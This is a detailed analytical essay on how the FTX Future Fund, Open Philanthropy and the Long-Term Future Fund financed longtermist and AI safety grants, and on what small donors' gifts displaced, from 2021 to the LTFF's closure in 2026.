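So few people could not evaluate that much money by themselves, so the fund tried other methods. It gave more than 100 outsiders, called regrantors, budgets of between $100,000 and a few million dollars to recommend grants from. Staff checked their choices mainly for possible harms and conflicts of interest, usually within 72 hours. The fund also held an open call, which attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks, and staff made some grants themselves. By mid-June the FTX Future Fund had made 262 grants and investments (the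 totals are rounded and do not add up exactly):

| Method | All grants | Total | AI grants | AI total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrantors | 168 | $31m | 60 | $11m |
| Open call | 69 | $27m | 15 | $5m |
| Staff | 25 | $73m | 1 | $5m |
| All | 262 | $132m | 76 | $20m |

Staff had expected that their best grants "would largely get funded anyway", and their experience was consistent with that. One of these grants was about $14 million for the Centre for Effective Altruism, which Open Philanthropy had supported for years. So a good part of the largest category probably replaced other funders' money, even though the donor had billions.

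Most of the regrants, by contrast, went to opportunities that staff would not otherwise have known about. In one case, a regrantor read a law student's paper on the Biological Weapons Convention and recommended a grant so that the student could work on biosecurity policy. The fund approved it within 24 hours, in time for the student to turn down a law firm. Staff thought they would have been happy to make about 80% of the regrants, by value, on their own judgement, but they had lacked knowledge of the people and projects. Todd and Applied Divinity Studies had both seen such knowledge as the advantage of small donors.

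Through its regrantors, the Future Fund competed directly with small funds. Regrantors made 110 of its 119 grants of less than $50,000, including many to students and to people moving into AI safety. One grant gave Thomas Kwa $37,500 for AI safety research. When readers asked how to reach a regrantor, someone pointed them to the LTFF, which was keen to hear from people who wanted to train for the same kind of work.

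If the LTFF had paid the $37,500 instead, the regrantor would have had that much more to give away, but regrantors were not short of money. The fund had set aside over $100 million for them until the end of September, and by mid-June they had used $31 million. More than half had made no grants. A few very active ones had used up their budgets, but the fund gave them more. For most regrantors, an extra $37,500 would probably have sat unused for a while, as the staff-time model predicts.

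Regranting also eased the shortage of staff time that had left room for small donors. It took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, and the Future Fund expected that to improve. If the programme had kept growing, small donors would have found fewer good people whom no large funder could reach. The fund's staff said it was too early to judge the new projects, so there is evidence that many of these grants were new but little evidence of how good they were.

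### Small donors as insurance

Small donors could also be useful if the large ones ran out of money. Todd suggested that some small donors save, so that the field would have reserves if effective altruism stopped attracting wealthy donors. Townsend called FTX's money a huge bet on cryptocurrency, most of it hard to sell, and noted that Facebook's shares had recently crashed as well.

The smooth version of Todd's model gives a rough estimate of what this insurance is worth. If two donors have $10 billion each, an extra dollar is worth 50, rising to 100 if one of them fails. With a 20% chance of failure, a dollar that a small donor holds until the outcome is clear has an expected value of 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 100 = 60, ignoring investment returns and losses from waiting. That is a fifth more than the dollar would achieve today.

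The gain disappears if the small donor's savings fall along with the large donor's fortune. In 2021, 80,000 Hours advised supporters to prefer investments unrelated to those of other effective altruist donors, whose wealth was concentrated in Facebook and FTX. In mid-2022, Forbes put Bankman-Fried's wealth at $24 billion, and the money committed to effective altruism peaked at close to $50 billion, by Sempere's (2022) estimate. Few people could have felt much urgency about diversifying then, but the Future Fund collapsed that November.

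## The Future Fund's collapse and the rise in funding bars, 2022–2023

The FTX Future Fund team, including Beckstead and Aschenbrenner, resigned in an open letter on 10 November 2022 (Reynolds, 2022, *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried's charity FTX Future Fund have quit*). They warned grantees that the fund would probably not honour its commitments. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day.

The fund had awarded $160 million by the start of September, according to Fortune (2022). Bloomberg News, citing one anonymous source, reported that about $90 million of promised grants would never be paid. If both figures are right, grantees may have lost around half of what the fund had awarded.

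One of them was Korbinian Kettnaker, who had started a PhD at Cambridge that October, relying on a $158,000 grant that the fund had approved but not yet paid. His college gave him until the end of January to find other money. He couldn't, and left on 1 February (Howcroft, 2023, *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment*).

Grantees who already had their money could not safely spend it either. US bankruptcy law can force people to return payments they received in the 90 days before a filing, which is known as a clawback. The nonprofit 1Day Sooner had received $350,000 in August for work on pandemic preparedness and vaccine access, but it left the money in the bank. Both the people still waiting for grants and those afraid to spend theirs therefore needed a new funder.

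### Open Philanthropy's pause

Open Philanthropy had no money in FTX, but it was now the obvious place for many of these grantees to apply. Within days of the collapse of the FTX Future Fund, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would have to raise its bar for longtermist grants. Besides FTX, he cited the fall in value of Open Philanthropy's own assets and the growing number of people doing longtermist work. Until it knew how far to raise the bar, Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and building the effective altruism community. It would still honour existing commitments and make some urgent grants, especially small ones that looked certain to meet the higher bar. The pause lasted until about the end of December.

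Open Philanthropy also invited applications from grantees of the FTX Future Fund, including those who wanted to set their grants aside for FTX's creditors. It said it would take the value of stability into account but otherwise apply its usual standard, and warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of applications. One reader suggested that it guarantee grantees against clawbacks, which might cost little and spare many people worry. Another pointed out that creditors are more likely to sue someone whose losses a foundation will cover. Open Philanthropy did not offer the guarantee. Separately from its grants to organisations, it paid a total of $753,162 in career-transition grants to individuals who had to change direction.

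Readers disagreed about how much of the Future Fund's portfolio should be rescued. One wanted Open Philanthropy to spend much more for about a year. Another suggested asking the fund's former staff which grants they were keenest on and starting with those, arguing that losing the money had not made the people or ideas any worse. A third doubted that FTX's support was much evidence of a project's quality, and preferred three-month exit grants for the weaker projects, which might never find another funder.

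### Ranking old grants to set a new bar

Karnofsky (2023) described the new bar in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*. The head of each grantmaking team ranked nearly all of its grants from the previous 18 months, and Karnofsky merged the lists. The exercise also covered some grants by funders linked to FTX. Rankers could split a large grant and place, for example, its first $1 million far above its second. Karnofsky's team then divided the ranking into tiers, with tier 1 the best, and calculated the cost of funding everything down to each tier.

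The team asked how much it could spend each year if the money had to last 20 to 50 years. With a 5% real return, spending about 8% of the starting capital each year would exhaust it in 20 years, and spending about 5.5% would exhaust it in 50. The team chose a funding bar that left room for spending to double before it reached the 20-year rate.

The new rule was to fund everything in tier 4 or better. Grantmakers could also fund a tier 5 grant if it took little time to investigate and they kept in mind that the money might later stop. About 40% of Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending over the previous 18 months would have reached tier 4, and about 70% tier 5. Karnofsky gave 55% as a reasonable single estimate of the share that would still pass.

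That percentage is a share of dollars, not of grants, so it is a poor guide for someone asking for $50,000. Haydn Belfield, a commenter, found 142 longtermist grants in roughly the same period, worth about $235 million. The ten largest accounted for $129 million, and one of these, a $38.9 million grant to the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, was a sixth of the total.

Other readers wanted Open Philanthropy to publish the tiers, partly so that other funders could see which gaps it was likely to leave. The heads of several organisations volunteered their own tiers. But one sceptic noted that a list of past grants would have included no information about applicants Open Philanthropy had refused. Those are the cases where a small fund most needs to know the offset rate.

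Another commenter, Bogdan Cirstea, thought 20 to 50 years was far too long a horizon for a funder that expected transformative AI much sooner. Karnofsky answered that extra money might be especially useful just before such AI arrived, when it would be clearer what to do, and that even a 10–25% chance of a longer wait was a reason to save some. He had also looked at the grants just below the bar and did not think they were good enough to justify spending faster. Half of the 20-year pace is about 4% of capital a year. If spending stayed at that rate and AGI arrived in ten years, *s*, the share of freed money that gets used in time in the earlier model, would be 0.4. Karnofsky expected room for growth, which would raise *s*.

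Benjamin Todd asked whether the marginal grant was now two or three times as valuable as before. Karnofsky had no good answer, and said the difficulty of such estimates was much of the reason for using a ranking. Berger (2024), by then Open Philanthropy's sole chief executive, came closer to an answer in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*. Open Philanthropy had expected the Future Fund to eventually give away tens of billions of dollars, so the collapse more than halved the money it expected for work on catastrophic risks. If returns are logarithmic, halving the money doubles the value of the next dollar.

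Berger also described a grant that no longer met Open Philanthropy's bar. Open Philanthropy had helped to buy Wytham Abbey, a venue near Oxford for workshops and conferences, when FTX's promises made money look abundant and led it to lower its bar. After the collapse, it asked the owner to sell. Berger regretted the damage the purchase did to other people's reputations, but did not think it was a mistake just because it fell below a later bar. When a funder's expected resources halve, some of its old grants should look too generous.

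### How a small fund's bar moves

A small fund can work out its bar by ranking its applications by score and adding up their costs until the money runs out. Suppose it has five:

| Application | Score | Cost | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | $40,000 | $40,000 |
| B | 3.4 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| C | 2.9 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| D | 2.5 | $50,000 | $200,000 |
| E | 2.0 | $100,000 | $300,000 |

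With $300,000, the fund can support all five applicants, and its bar is 2.0. With $200,000, it stops after D and the bar is 2.5. With $150,000, it stops after C and the bar is 2.9. The bar can also rise when the fund loses no money. Suppose the fund still has $300,000 and a sixth applicant asks for $100,000 with a score of 3.0. That application ranks above C, so the money runs out after D, E gets nothing, and the bar rises to 2.5.

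The Long-Term Future Fund did this calculation with real applications in August 2023. A lead manager scores each application from −5 to +5, other managers may add scores, and the fund makes the grant if the average is above its threshold. Zero is supposed to mean the grant would do no more good than burning the money, and a negative score means it would do harm. In practice, one manager gave low positive scores to grants that seemed slightly harmful, so that more confident colleagues could win the vote. Managers also scored carefully only near the threshold. A grant at 2.9 is therefore probably better than one at 2.0, but the scores don't show how much better.

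Caleb Parikh ranked the previous six months' applications and added up their costs:

| Threshold | When the LTFF used it | Cost of funding everything above it for six months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Before November 2022 | About $7.5 million |
| 2.5 | November 2022 to July 2023 | About $5 million |
| 2.9 | August 2023 | Between $1 million and $5 million |

Parikh and Linchuan Zhang blended real applications into fictional ones to show donors what each step meant. Raising the bar from 2.0 to 2.5 would rule out $85,000 for a year's funding for a computer scientist who wants to switch to theoretical work on how AI agents reason and choose, and whose earlier grant for safety training led to little. It would also rule out $11,000 for extra human evaluations in a study of ways to fine-tune language models. Zhang described a common type of applicant in the same range: a recent graduate of a leading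 university who wants a stipend for a research project that a mentor likes but the fund's managers don't find compelling.

Raising the bar to 2.9 was more painful because it put at risk grants such as $75,000 for a promising machine learning graduate to spend nine months on safety evaluations with a senior researcher, or $15,000 to translate a series of essays about AI into Spanish. Some grants of this kind would still have passed, since 2.9 falls partway through the group of grants that $5 million would pay for.

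### Lost money or more applicants

With the applications the LTFF was getting in 2023, which were more numerous and, on average, better, keeping its old threshold would have cost $7.5 million per half-year. The fund had never spent that much in six months. Its past spending was around $5 million to $6 million per half-year, and staying within that range would have meant raising the threshold to between 2.3 and 2.5, assuming costs change evenly between the rows of the table. Applications alone can therefore account for most of the first step, to 2.5, and perhaps all of it. The fund then raised the threshold from 2.5 to 2.9 because it expected to run short of money, as Linch and calebp confirm. Very roughly half of the total rise of 0.9 points came from the change in applications and half from the expected shortage.

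Asya Bergal, who chaired the LTFF and also worked at Open Philanthropy, instead estimated the 2.5 figure from the money and funding gaps across the whole longtermist field. The big change in that field in November 2022 was the loss of FTX. Some of the LTFF's new applicants may also have been people the Future Fund would have supported. If so, their applications added to demand at the LTFF because funding had been lost elsewhere.

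Karnofsky expected Open Philanthropy's longtermist spending to stay flat or rise, even though only 55% of its past spending would have cleared the new bar. New projects therefore had to replace the other 45%. Berger later estimated that the set of projects above the bar had been growing by around 50% a year. Over 18 months that multiplies it by 1.5^1.5, or about 1.84, so a funder with a flat budget could afford only the best 54% (1/1.84) of its earlier grants. The close match with Karnofsky's 55% is partly luck, since both figures are rough and the abandoned FTX projects were on top of that growth. But it suggests that Open Philanthropy raised its bar mainly because it had more good projects to fund, not because it had decided to spend less.

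The lost money also mattered. Growth in applications raises a funding bar only if money fails to keep pace, and in early 2022 Open Philanthropy expected FTX to supply much more money. Berger reports in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* that Open Philanthropy's own assets lost almost half their value that year. This made it harder for Open Philanthropy to fill the gap by spending more.

### Less displacement, but less to give

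A higher bar at Open Philanthropy changes what a small fund's grant displaces. Suppose the bar rises from 8 to 10, in the same units of value per dollar as before, and that Open Philanthropy pays in full for anything above it. Suppose also that it promptly spends any money a small fund saves it on a project at the bar:

| Project's value per dollar | Small fund's dollar when the bar is 8 | Small fund's dollar when the bar is 10 |
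|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 (full offset) | 10 (full offset) |
| 9 | 8 (full offset) | 9 (no offset) |
| 7 | 7 (no offset) | 7 (no offset) |

The project worth 9 is the kind of project that lost Open Philanthropy's support in 2023. A small fund that pays for it now adds to the project's budget instead of saving Open Philanthropy money. Karnofsky's 55% gives a rough idea of how often this happened. In early 2022, a $50,000 grant to a project that Open Philanthropy was certain to support would have added nothing to its budget. If the chance of that support fell to 55%, the same grant added $22,500 on average.

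But the table also shows that the newly dropped project is not the best use of the small fund's dollar. A fully offset gift to the project worth 12 now does 10 units of good, because the next-best project, which receives the freed money, is better than before. The small fund should prefer the dropped project only if it rates that project more highly than Open Philanthropy does, or if the freed money would sit idle. If waiting destroys a tenth or more of the freed money's value, the gift to the better project loses its advantage.

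Money that Open Philanthropy saved on one grant could have gone unspent. A rule of funding everything down to a certain tier resembles the fixed bar that Applied Divinity Studies had worried about in 2021, since money saved on one grant need not fund another. Berger reported that Open Philanthropy's grants on catastrophic risks did not grow much in 2023, when it was busy hiring. Those grants had increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022, while the staff making them had only doubled. But Berger had written a year earlier that these areas could now absorb more money than before, and that falling assets made the choice between them and global health much more direct. This suggests that Open Philanthropy had other uses for the money it saved.

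Small funds were poorly placed to benefit from the lower displacement because their own donors were cutting back. The LTFF received $7.4 million in 2022. Donors other than Open Philanthropy gave 60% of this, or about $2.2 million per half-year. In August 2023 Parikh expected only about $700,000 from individuals over the next six months, before any matching money from Open Philanthropy. The two figures may not cover exactly the same donors, but the fall is large. Linch and calebp blamed the FTX crash, larger funding gaps at other longtermist organisations, and poor returns on technology shares and cryptocurrency.

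If a small fund's budget falls from $5 million to $3 million per half-year while its average offset rate falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the amount it adds to its grantees' budgets falls only from $2.5 million to $2.4 million, because the lower offset rate almost makes up for the lost donations. But a fund that has had to raise its own threshold to 2.9 may reject the same projects that Open Philanthropy has just dropped.

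### Offsets that continued

Open Philanthropy still offset other funders' grants to projects above its new bar. In the comments under its review of 2023, an anonymous applicant described discussing a grant with it around the end of 2022 and, during the discussions, receiving $200,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a smaller funder financed mainly by the programmer Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy then approved the lower of two possible budgets, minus the $200,000. The applicant understood why, but thought it unfair that Open Philanthropy could now spend $200,000 on other things it liked while the Survival and Flourishing Fund had added nothing to its own priorities. The applicant also regretted not making clear that some of the $200,000 could have paid for other work.

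The commenter who first raised the case accused Open Philanthropy of promising funding and then cutting it, but later withdrew the accusation. An Open Philanthropy employee agreed that it was generally not good practice to commit to a grant and then fully offset another funder's money.

A researcher in the same discussion did not object to having a grant offset. After an FTX grant fell through, this researcher applied to Open Philanthropy for salary for a fixed period, got a smaller grant from someone else in the meantime, and received only the difference from Open Philanthropy. More money would not have led to more work, so the full offset did not harm the project.

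Oliver Habryka, an LTFF manager who had also recommended grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, proposed a compromise for funders who disagree about an organisation's budget, in which each pays half of the budget it prefers. If one thinks the organisation should have $300,000 and the other $500,000, they pay $150,000 and $250,000, and it gets $400,000. This is close to the midpoint GiveWell chose for the Schistosomiasis Control Initiative in 2014, and it stops either funder from leaving the other to cover the whole cost. But the organisation might have received more from the keener funder alone, which would have been willing to pay the full $500,000.

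## The Long-Term Future Fund's separation from Open Philanthropy, from 2023

By 2023, EA Funds was the largest source of small longtermist grants, according to Linch and calebp, so it was an obvious place to apply for anyone who did not want to depend on Open Philanthropy. But EA Funds' Long-Term Future Fund depended on Open Philanthropy for much of its money and for its chair. The two began to separate in August 2023. Open Philanthropy staff had proposed this earlier that year, and Caleb Parikh, who ran EA Funds, worked out the changes with them.

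### Shared staff and money

Asya Bergal became the LTFF's chair in February 2021 and joined Open Philanthropy two months later. Max Daniel, who chaired the EA Infrastructure Fund, a sister fund that supports the effective altruism community, joined Open Philanthropy in November 2022. Both worked for EA Funds as volunteers. Claire Zabel supervised them at Open Philanthropy. She also sat on the board of Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), the charity that housed EA Funds, and regularly met Parikh to hear about the funds and offer advice.

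An applicant Open Philanthropy had turned down could therefore apply to the LTFF and have an Open Philanthropy employee help decide that application too. Bergal explains in *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (abergal, 2023) that usually only one manager looked at an application before she gave a second opinion. Rebecca Kagan, a former manager, commented that managers had little time to evaluate ambitious new organisations and were more likely to rely on Open Philanthropy's view of them. The two funders could easily make the same mistakes. But the overlap also had benefits, since Bergal's experience at the LTFF led her to push her Open Philanthropy team to make grants faster.

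In 2022, Open Philanthropy supplied 40% of the LTFF's funding (roughly $3.0 million) and 84% of the Infrastructure Fund's (roughly $8.4 million). It also paid all of EA Funds' running costs, about $700,000 a year. Open Philanthropy had earlier recommended $7.8 million over two years for the two funds to regrant. In February 2023 it recommended another $3.15 million, including $150,000 for running costs, according to Good Ventures. Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (May 2023) lists a further $3.37 million three months later.

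As Zhang and Parikh acknowledged, Open Philanthropy could still offset public donations under this arrangement. It could not change a grant it had already fixed, but it could make the next one smaller. Suppose the LTFF can use $6 million every six months and Open Philanthropy aims to bring it up to that amount. If the public gives $2 million, Open Philanthropy gives $4 million. If the public starts giving $3 million, the fund has an extra $1 million for one period, and then Open Philanthropy's next grant falls to $3 million. There is no evidence that Open Philanthropy followed a rule this exact, but it made two grants in four months, which gave it plenty of chances to adjust.

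### The new terms

Bergal and Daniel would step down as chairs, and EA Funds was unlikely to let anyone chair a fund while working at Open Philanthropy again. Open Philanthropy staff could still serve as ordinary fund managers. Parikh would meet another board member instead of Zabel. Parikh hoped the changes would make grantees more willing to disagree with Open Philanthropy and would leave EA Funds free to support work that Open Philanthropy found less promising. Each organisation would also be less exposed to damage from the other's actions.

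Open Philanthropy offered each fund $2 for every $1 that others donated, instead of a fixed grant. The offer ran for six months and was capped at $3.5 million per fund, so a fund needed $1.75 million in donations to get the full match. Open Philanthropy might offer another match afterwards, probably at a lower rate, but did not promise one.

The match excluded anyone who gave more than $5 million a year to the two funds combined, or who seemed to give more than $20 million a year to effective altruist and longtermist causes. Zabel thought matching such donors could make the funds more dependent on existing major funders. Without the exclusion, one such donor could have claimed the LTFF's whole match with a single $1.75 million gift.

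A two-to-one match has the same effect as a budget-share limit of two thirds. If the LTFF raised exactly $1.75 million, Open Philanthropy would supply 67% of its new money, up from 40% in 2022, but outside donors would now determine how much Open Philanthropy gave. Zabel wrote that the match was meant to amplify the judgement of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and thought them worth supporting. She warned them not to read the match as a strong endorsement.

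### The August budgets

Parikh estimated on 2 August that the LTFF could make good use of $1 million a month, given its funding bar at the time. At the recent rate of giving, donors would supply $120,000 a month, which the match would raise to $360,000. Another $213,000 a month in matched donations would close the remaining gap of $640,000. The Infrastructure Fund needed $800,000 a month and expected $67,000, or about $200,000 with the match, so it was looking for another $200,000 a month in donations.

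The LTFF's calculation overlooked the cap. Closing the gap in this way would have required $2 million in donations over six months and $4 million from Open Philanthropy, which had offered at most $3.5 million. The fund really needed $2.5 million from donors, or $1.78 million more than it expected, not $1.28 million more. Linch and calebp published a new budget on 29 August that allowed for the cap and added $200,000 for running costs:

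| Six months | 2 August budget | 29 August budget |
|---|---|---|
| Spending target | $6.0m | $6.2m |
| Donations expected without an appeal | $0.72m | $0.7m |
| Match on those donations | $1.44m | $1.4m |
| Shortfall | $3.84m | $4.1m |
| Further donations needed | $1.28m | $2.0m |
| Match on the further donations | $2.56m | $2.1m |

### When the match added value

For a donor, the match meant an offset rate of −2. Putting that into the earlier formula, with *p* as the value of another dollar to the LTFF, makes a matched gift worth

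3*p* − 2*b*

per dollar. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, that is 14, compared with 10 for an unmatched gift. The matching money was not free, since Zabel wrote that it would probably have gone to other longtermist grants.

Like any match, this one helped only if *p* was larger than *b*. If Open Philanthropy's other grants were more than one and a half times as good as the LTFF's, a matched gift did harm, because each dollar donated moved two of Open Philanthropy's dollars away from better work. In reply to a commenter, Zhang similarly calculated that the match made a gift 1.2 times as valuable for a donor who valued Open Philanthropy's dollar at 90% of the LTFF's, and 2.8 times as valuable for one who valued it at 10%.

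Michael St. Jules, another commenter, asked whether Open Philanthropy might otherwise hold on to the matching money. If waiting would have halved that money's value, the matched dollar in the example was worth 30 − 8 = 22.

So far *p* has been 10, as if Open Philanthropy never offset the LTFF's own grants. As before, *p* falls to 9 with half offset and to 8 with full offset. The value of a donor's dollar depends on both offsets:

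| Open Philanthropy's support for the LTFF | LTFF's grants not offset | Half offset | Fully offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by $1 for each $1 donated | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Two-to-one match | 14 | 11 | 8 |
| Does not respond to donations | 10 | 9 | 8 |

In the last column, the terms of Open Philanthropy's support make no difference, because the LTFF only pays for things Open Philanthropy would have paid for anyway. A donor gained from the separation only to the extent that the LTFF made grants Open Philanthropy would not have made. Zhang and Parikh believed it made some, but they thought any particular grant on their list of highlights would have had a fairly high chance of getting money from somewhere else.

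If other donors were going to reach the $1.75 million cap anyway, one more gift only made the match run out sooner, so its offset rate was zero. When donors had given $1.28 million, Zhang guessed that the match had about a 60% chance of filling. A donor who accepted that guess should have used an expected offset rate of 0.4 × (−2) = −0.8, which makes a dollar worth 11.6.

St. Jules also suggested that the match might be a polite way for Open Philanthropy to stop funding the LTFF, like the last large grant it made when it spun off its criminal justice work. Open Philanthropy had just raised its bar for grants, and it might now prefer to find small grants itself, especially since Bergal and Daniel could give it more of their time. The suggestion proved right, at least about the money. By April 2025, Open Philanthropy was paying for EA Funds' operations but none of its grants, according to *EA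 Funds and CEA are merging* (calebp, Robinson and Howie, 2025). Both sides had wanted the fund to find other donors, so this does not show that Open Philanthropy had thought poorly of the LTFF.

### What the match raised

By 13 September, the LTFF had about $1.1 million in donations and firm promises, and the Infrastructure Fund had about $500,000. Zhang no longer considered either fund severely short of money, though the LTFF could still spend only about $550,000 a month.

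On 21 December, Zhang announced that the LTFF's match was full. The Infrastructure Fund had claimed only $1.3 million of its $3.5 million match, which implies about $650,000 in donations, and Zhang expected it not to claim the rest by the deadline at the end of January.

The LTFF had therefore received at least $1.75 million from donors in under five months, whereas Parikh had expected $720,000 in six. The Infrastructure Fund also beat its forecast of about $400,000, but by much less. Both funds offered the same match, so the match does not explain why the LTFF did so much better. It is unclear how much either fund would have raised without a match, because donors were responding to an urgent public appeal and some always give in December. Any money from donors who would otherwise have supported other AI safety groups was a transfer within the field.

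Good Ventures' *Effective Altruism Funds* (December 2023) records $5,026,513 that month for the two funds' grants and running costs. The matches totaled $4.8 million, so this was probably Open Philanthropy's matching money plus a little extra for operations.

During the appeal, Parikh guessed that $100 now was as useful to the funds as $140 in three months, or $350 in six months, after the match had ended. Most of the $350 reflects the match, which turned $100 into $300. The commenter Jeff Kaufman pointed out that donors generally care about what is useful to the world, not just to a fund. With *p* = 10 and *b* = 8, a matched $100 does as much good as an unmatched $140.

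Tyler Maule, another commenter, doubted that the LTFF could need money so much more urgently then than in three months. He offered to give to the LTFF at once if it would pass 120% of the amount to EA Funds' Animal Welfare Fund in December. With Open Philanthropy's match, a $10,000 gift would have brought the LTFF $30,000. After paying out $12,000, it would have kept $18,000, all of it in effect from Open Philanthropy. Maule admitted that this looked like an abuse of the match and suggested not matching such gifts. Zhang welcomed the offer as a fallback.

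### Too few grantmakers

Along with its money problems, the LTFF had many more applications to handle. In 2020 it received 211 applications and made 34 grants worth about $1.3 million. In the year to March 2023 it received 878 and made 263 grants worth about $9.1 million. Bergal thought much of the improvement in the fund's impact came from replacing three funding rounds a year with an application form that was always open, which brought in projects that other funders never saw.

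The Long-Term Future Fund's managers usually worked on it for only three to ten hours a week, alongside other jobs, and EA Funds had one full-time employee. From January 2022 to April 2023, half of applicants waited more than 29 days for an answer. The FTX collapse brought more applications and made each decision harder. Bergal wrote that the fund had gone from a "lively epistemic forum" to a "solitary grantmaking machine". She had stopped requiring detailed public reports on grants and let some grantees stay out of the public record, and those grantees received 11% of the money the fund recommended over those 16 months.

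Joel Becker asked in a comment why the LTFF found it so hard to hire when the Future Fund had recruited well over a hundred regrantors. Bergal answered that a regrantor could choose when to work and which grants to make, whereas an LTFF manager had to deal with whatever applications came in. Weaker evaluators did not save her much time, because she felt she had to reread the applications herself.

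Bergal still thought the fund had done a lot of good. She hoped other funders would take over some of its niche, which would reduce its workload.

### Reasons not to donate

Zhang and Parikh included several objections in their own appeal. A fund has less control over independent grantees than an organisation has over its staff, so it may fail to stop someone from publishing dangerous information or damaging the field's reputation. Small grants may keep talented people moving from one stipend to the next when they would do more in an ordinary job. Pooling donations also gives more power to a single grantmaker, which conflicts with the fund's aim of making the field less centralised. They considered these problems structural and did not expect to solve them.

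Other donors thought EA Funds favoured insiders. One long-time effective altruist donor said the LTFF and the Infrastructure Fund had come to look like a "slush fund" for friends of Open Philanthropy and Effective Ventures, but later conceded this might be unfair to the LTFF. Zhang pointed to the fund's latest report and asked for examples of bad grants. Kagan's account from inside the LTFF partly supports the complaint. She said managers relied heavily on personal networks, so applicants they already knew were much more likely to get money. She wanted the fund to hire people with more time, even if they had less expertise. When Becker made a similar suggestion, Parikh replied that trying out weaker candidates had made the managers less keen to hire more of them, but keener to create junior positions.

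A commenter called sapphire was ready to give $300,000 to $400,000 but worried that AI safety work was helping companies build more powerful AI. With the match, the gift would have brought the LTFF $900,000 to $1.2 million, or 15–20% of what it hoped to spend in six months. Zhang thought no one could be more than about 60–70% sure that any longtermist project would do more good than harm, and saying so may have lost the fund the donation.

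The slow replies also hurt the fund's reputation. When money ran short in 2023, managers paused roughly the lowest-ranked 40% of the grants above their funding bar. One commenter under *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations* had applied at the end of April, emailed twice over four months and heard nothing. The fund apologised. Another commenter wrote that dealing with EA Funds was a significant part of the decision to close AI Safety Support.

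The charity Giving What We Can recommended the LTFF anyway. In *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators*, it praised the LTFF's applicants and basic process for choosing among them, but said the fund needed to reply faster and record better reasons for its grants. The charity found no clear reason to prefer the LTFF to a similar fund at Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors. Its evaluations took about ten researcher-days each, so they checked the process more than whether the grants had worked.

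### A smaller fund

The LTFF spent less after the separation. The figures below come from *April 2023: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) and *May 2023 to March 2024: Long-Term Future Fund grant recommendations* (Zhang, Parikh and colleagues, 2024):

| Period | Grants paid | Total | Average per month | Applications accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 to April 2023 | 327 | $12.2m | $760,000 | 37% |
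| May 2023 to March 2024 | 141 | $5.4m | $490,000 | 19% |

(The $12 million that Zhang and Parikh gave for 2022 alone is hard to reconcile with the first row. *Long-Term Future Fund Ask Us Anything (September 2023)* (2023) puts that year at about $10 million.)

The Infrastructure Fund shrank far more. Linch (2024) reported in *Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund* that the fund paid out $1.39 million in the nine and a half months to March 2024, compared with $7.6 million at its target rate.

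The LTFF's funding bar peaked around September 2023 and had returned to its early-2023 level by the time Zhang and colleagues wrote their report. They expected the bar to vary more from then on because the fund relied more on individual donors and less on one major supporter, which made its income harder to predict.

The managers advertised for a full-time chair, but Parikh filled the position, and Zhang joined EA Funds full-time, focusing on the LTFF. In December 2023 the same team launched the ARM Fund, for donors who wanted to support only work on catastrophic risks from AI.

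*A Qualitative Case for LTFF* (Linch, December 2024) argued that the fund needed well over $1 million a year, which would pay for about ten people. In August 2023, the managers had said they could use that much in a month. The later figure was a minimum, but it suggests how far their expectations had fallen. By mid-2026, an outside estimate put the LTFF's grants at around $3 million a year, though this was a rough guess because the fund had not published a payout report in a long time.

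### Who paid for the staff

By April 2025, Open Philanthropy was no longer providing any of the money for the LTFF's grants. An extra donation to the LTFF could therefore no longer lead Open Philanthropy to cut that funding, though Open Philanthropy could still offset the grants themselves. It was also still paying for the staff and systems behind the grants. Zhang had estimated the LTFF's fair share of running costs at $400,000 a year. If Open Philanthropy had stopped paying, covering that amount would have taken about 13% of $3 million in annual donations.

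The LTFF's host, Effective Ventures, also depended on Open Philanthropy. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2025* (2025) describes Open Philanthropy as the source of most of the charity's funding. Because Effective Ventures was winding down, EA Funds arranged to merge with the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) in July 2025, and it stopped processing new grants for two months during the merger. Parikh and CEA's leaders expected Open Philanthropy to keep paying for EA Funds' operations through its support for CEA, and were looking for other donors to share the cost.

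CEA still constrained the LTFF's choices after the fund separated from Open Philanthropy. Parikh was often most excited about unusual grants, such as those to individuals, for-profit companies or work close to political advocacy. These could create legal or reputational risks for CEA, and Parikh increasingly took those risks into account when deciding which grants to consider.

### Closure in August 2026

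In the summer of 2026, the compiler of a list of AI safety funders warned applicants that the LTFF was in a "transitional period" and that payments might be late. On 11 August, EA Funds announced that the fund was closing. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* (Parikh, 2026) gave the difficulties with CEA as one reason. Other funders had also started making many small AI safety grants, as Bergal had hoped in 2023, and the fund's managers thought they could do more good in other work.

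The LTFF closed with about $3.7 million unspent, more than a year's grants at its estimated recent pace, so it probably did not close for lack of money. Over nine years it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* (Lundin, 2026). It paid out half of that money between January 2022 and March 2024.

About $0.9 million of the balance went to start the Transformative AI Fund, which has a new full-time team led by Lowe Lundin, with Parikh as an adviser. Parikh did not want the new team to inherit a reputation that others had earned. Giving What We Can took a similar view and will evaluate the new fund separately in early 2027, according to its *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund*.

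The LTFF's managers kept control of the other $2.8 million. They planned to give most of it away in late 2026 through Lightcone Commons, a platform set up by LTFF manager Oliver Habryka where several funders choose grants together. Lightcone waived its 5% fees, which could have come to about $140,000. A commenter pointed out that the managers might still favour friends and former colleagues, which is hard to avoid in such a small field.

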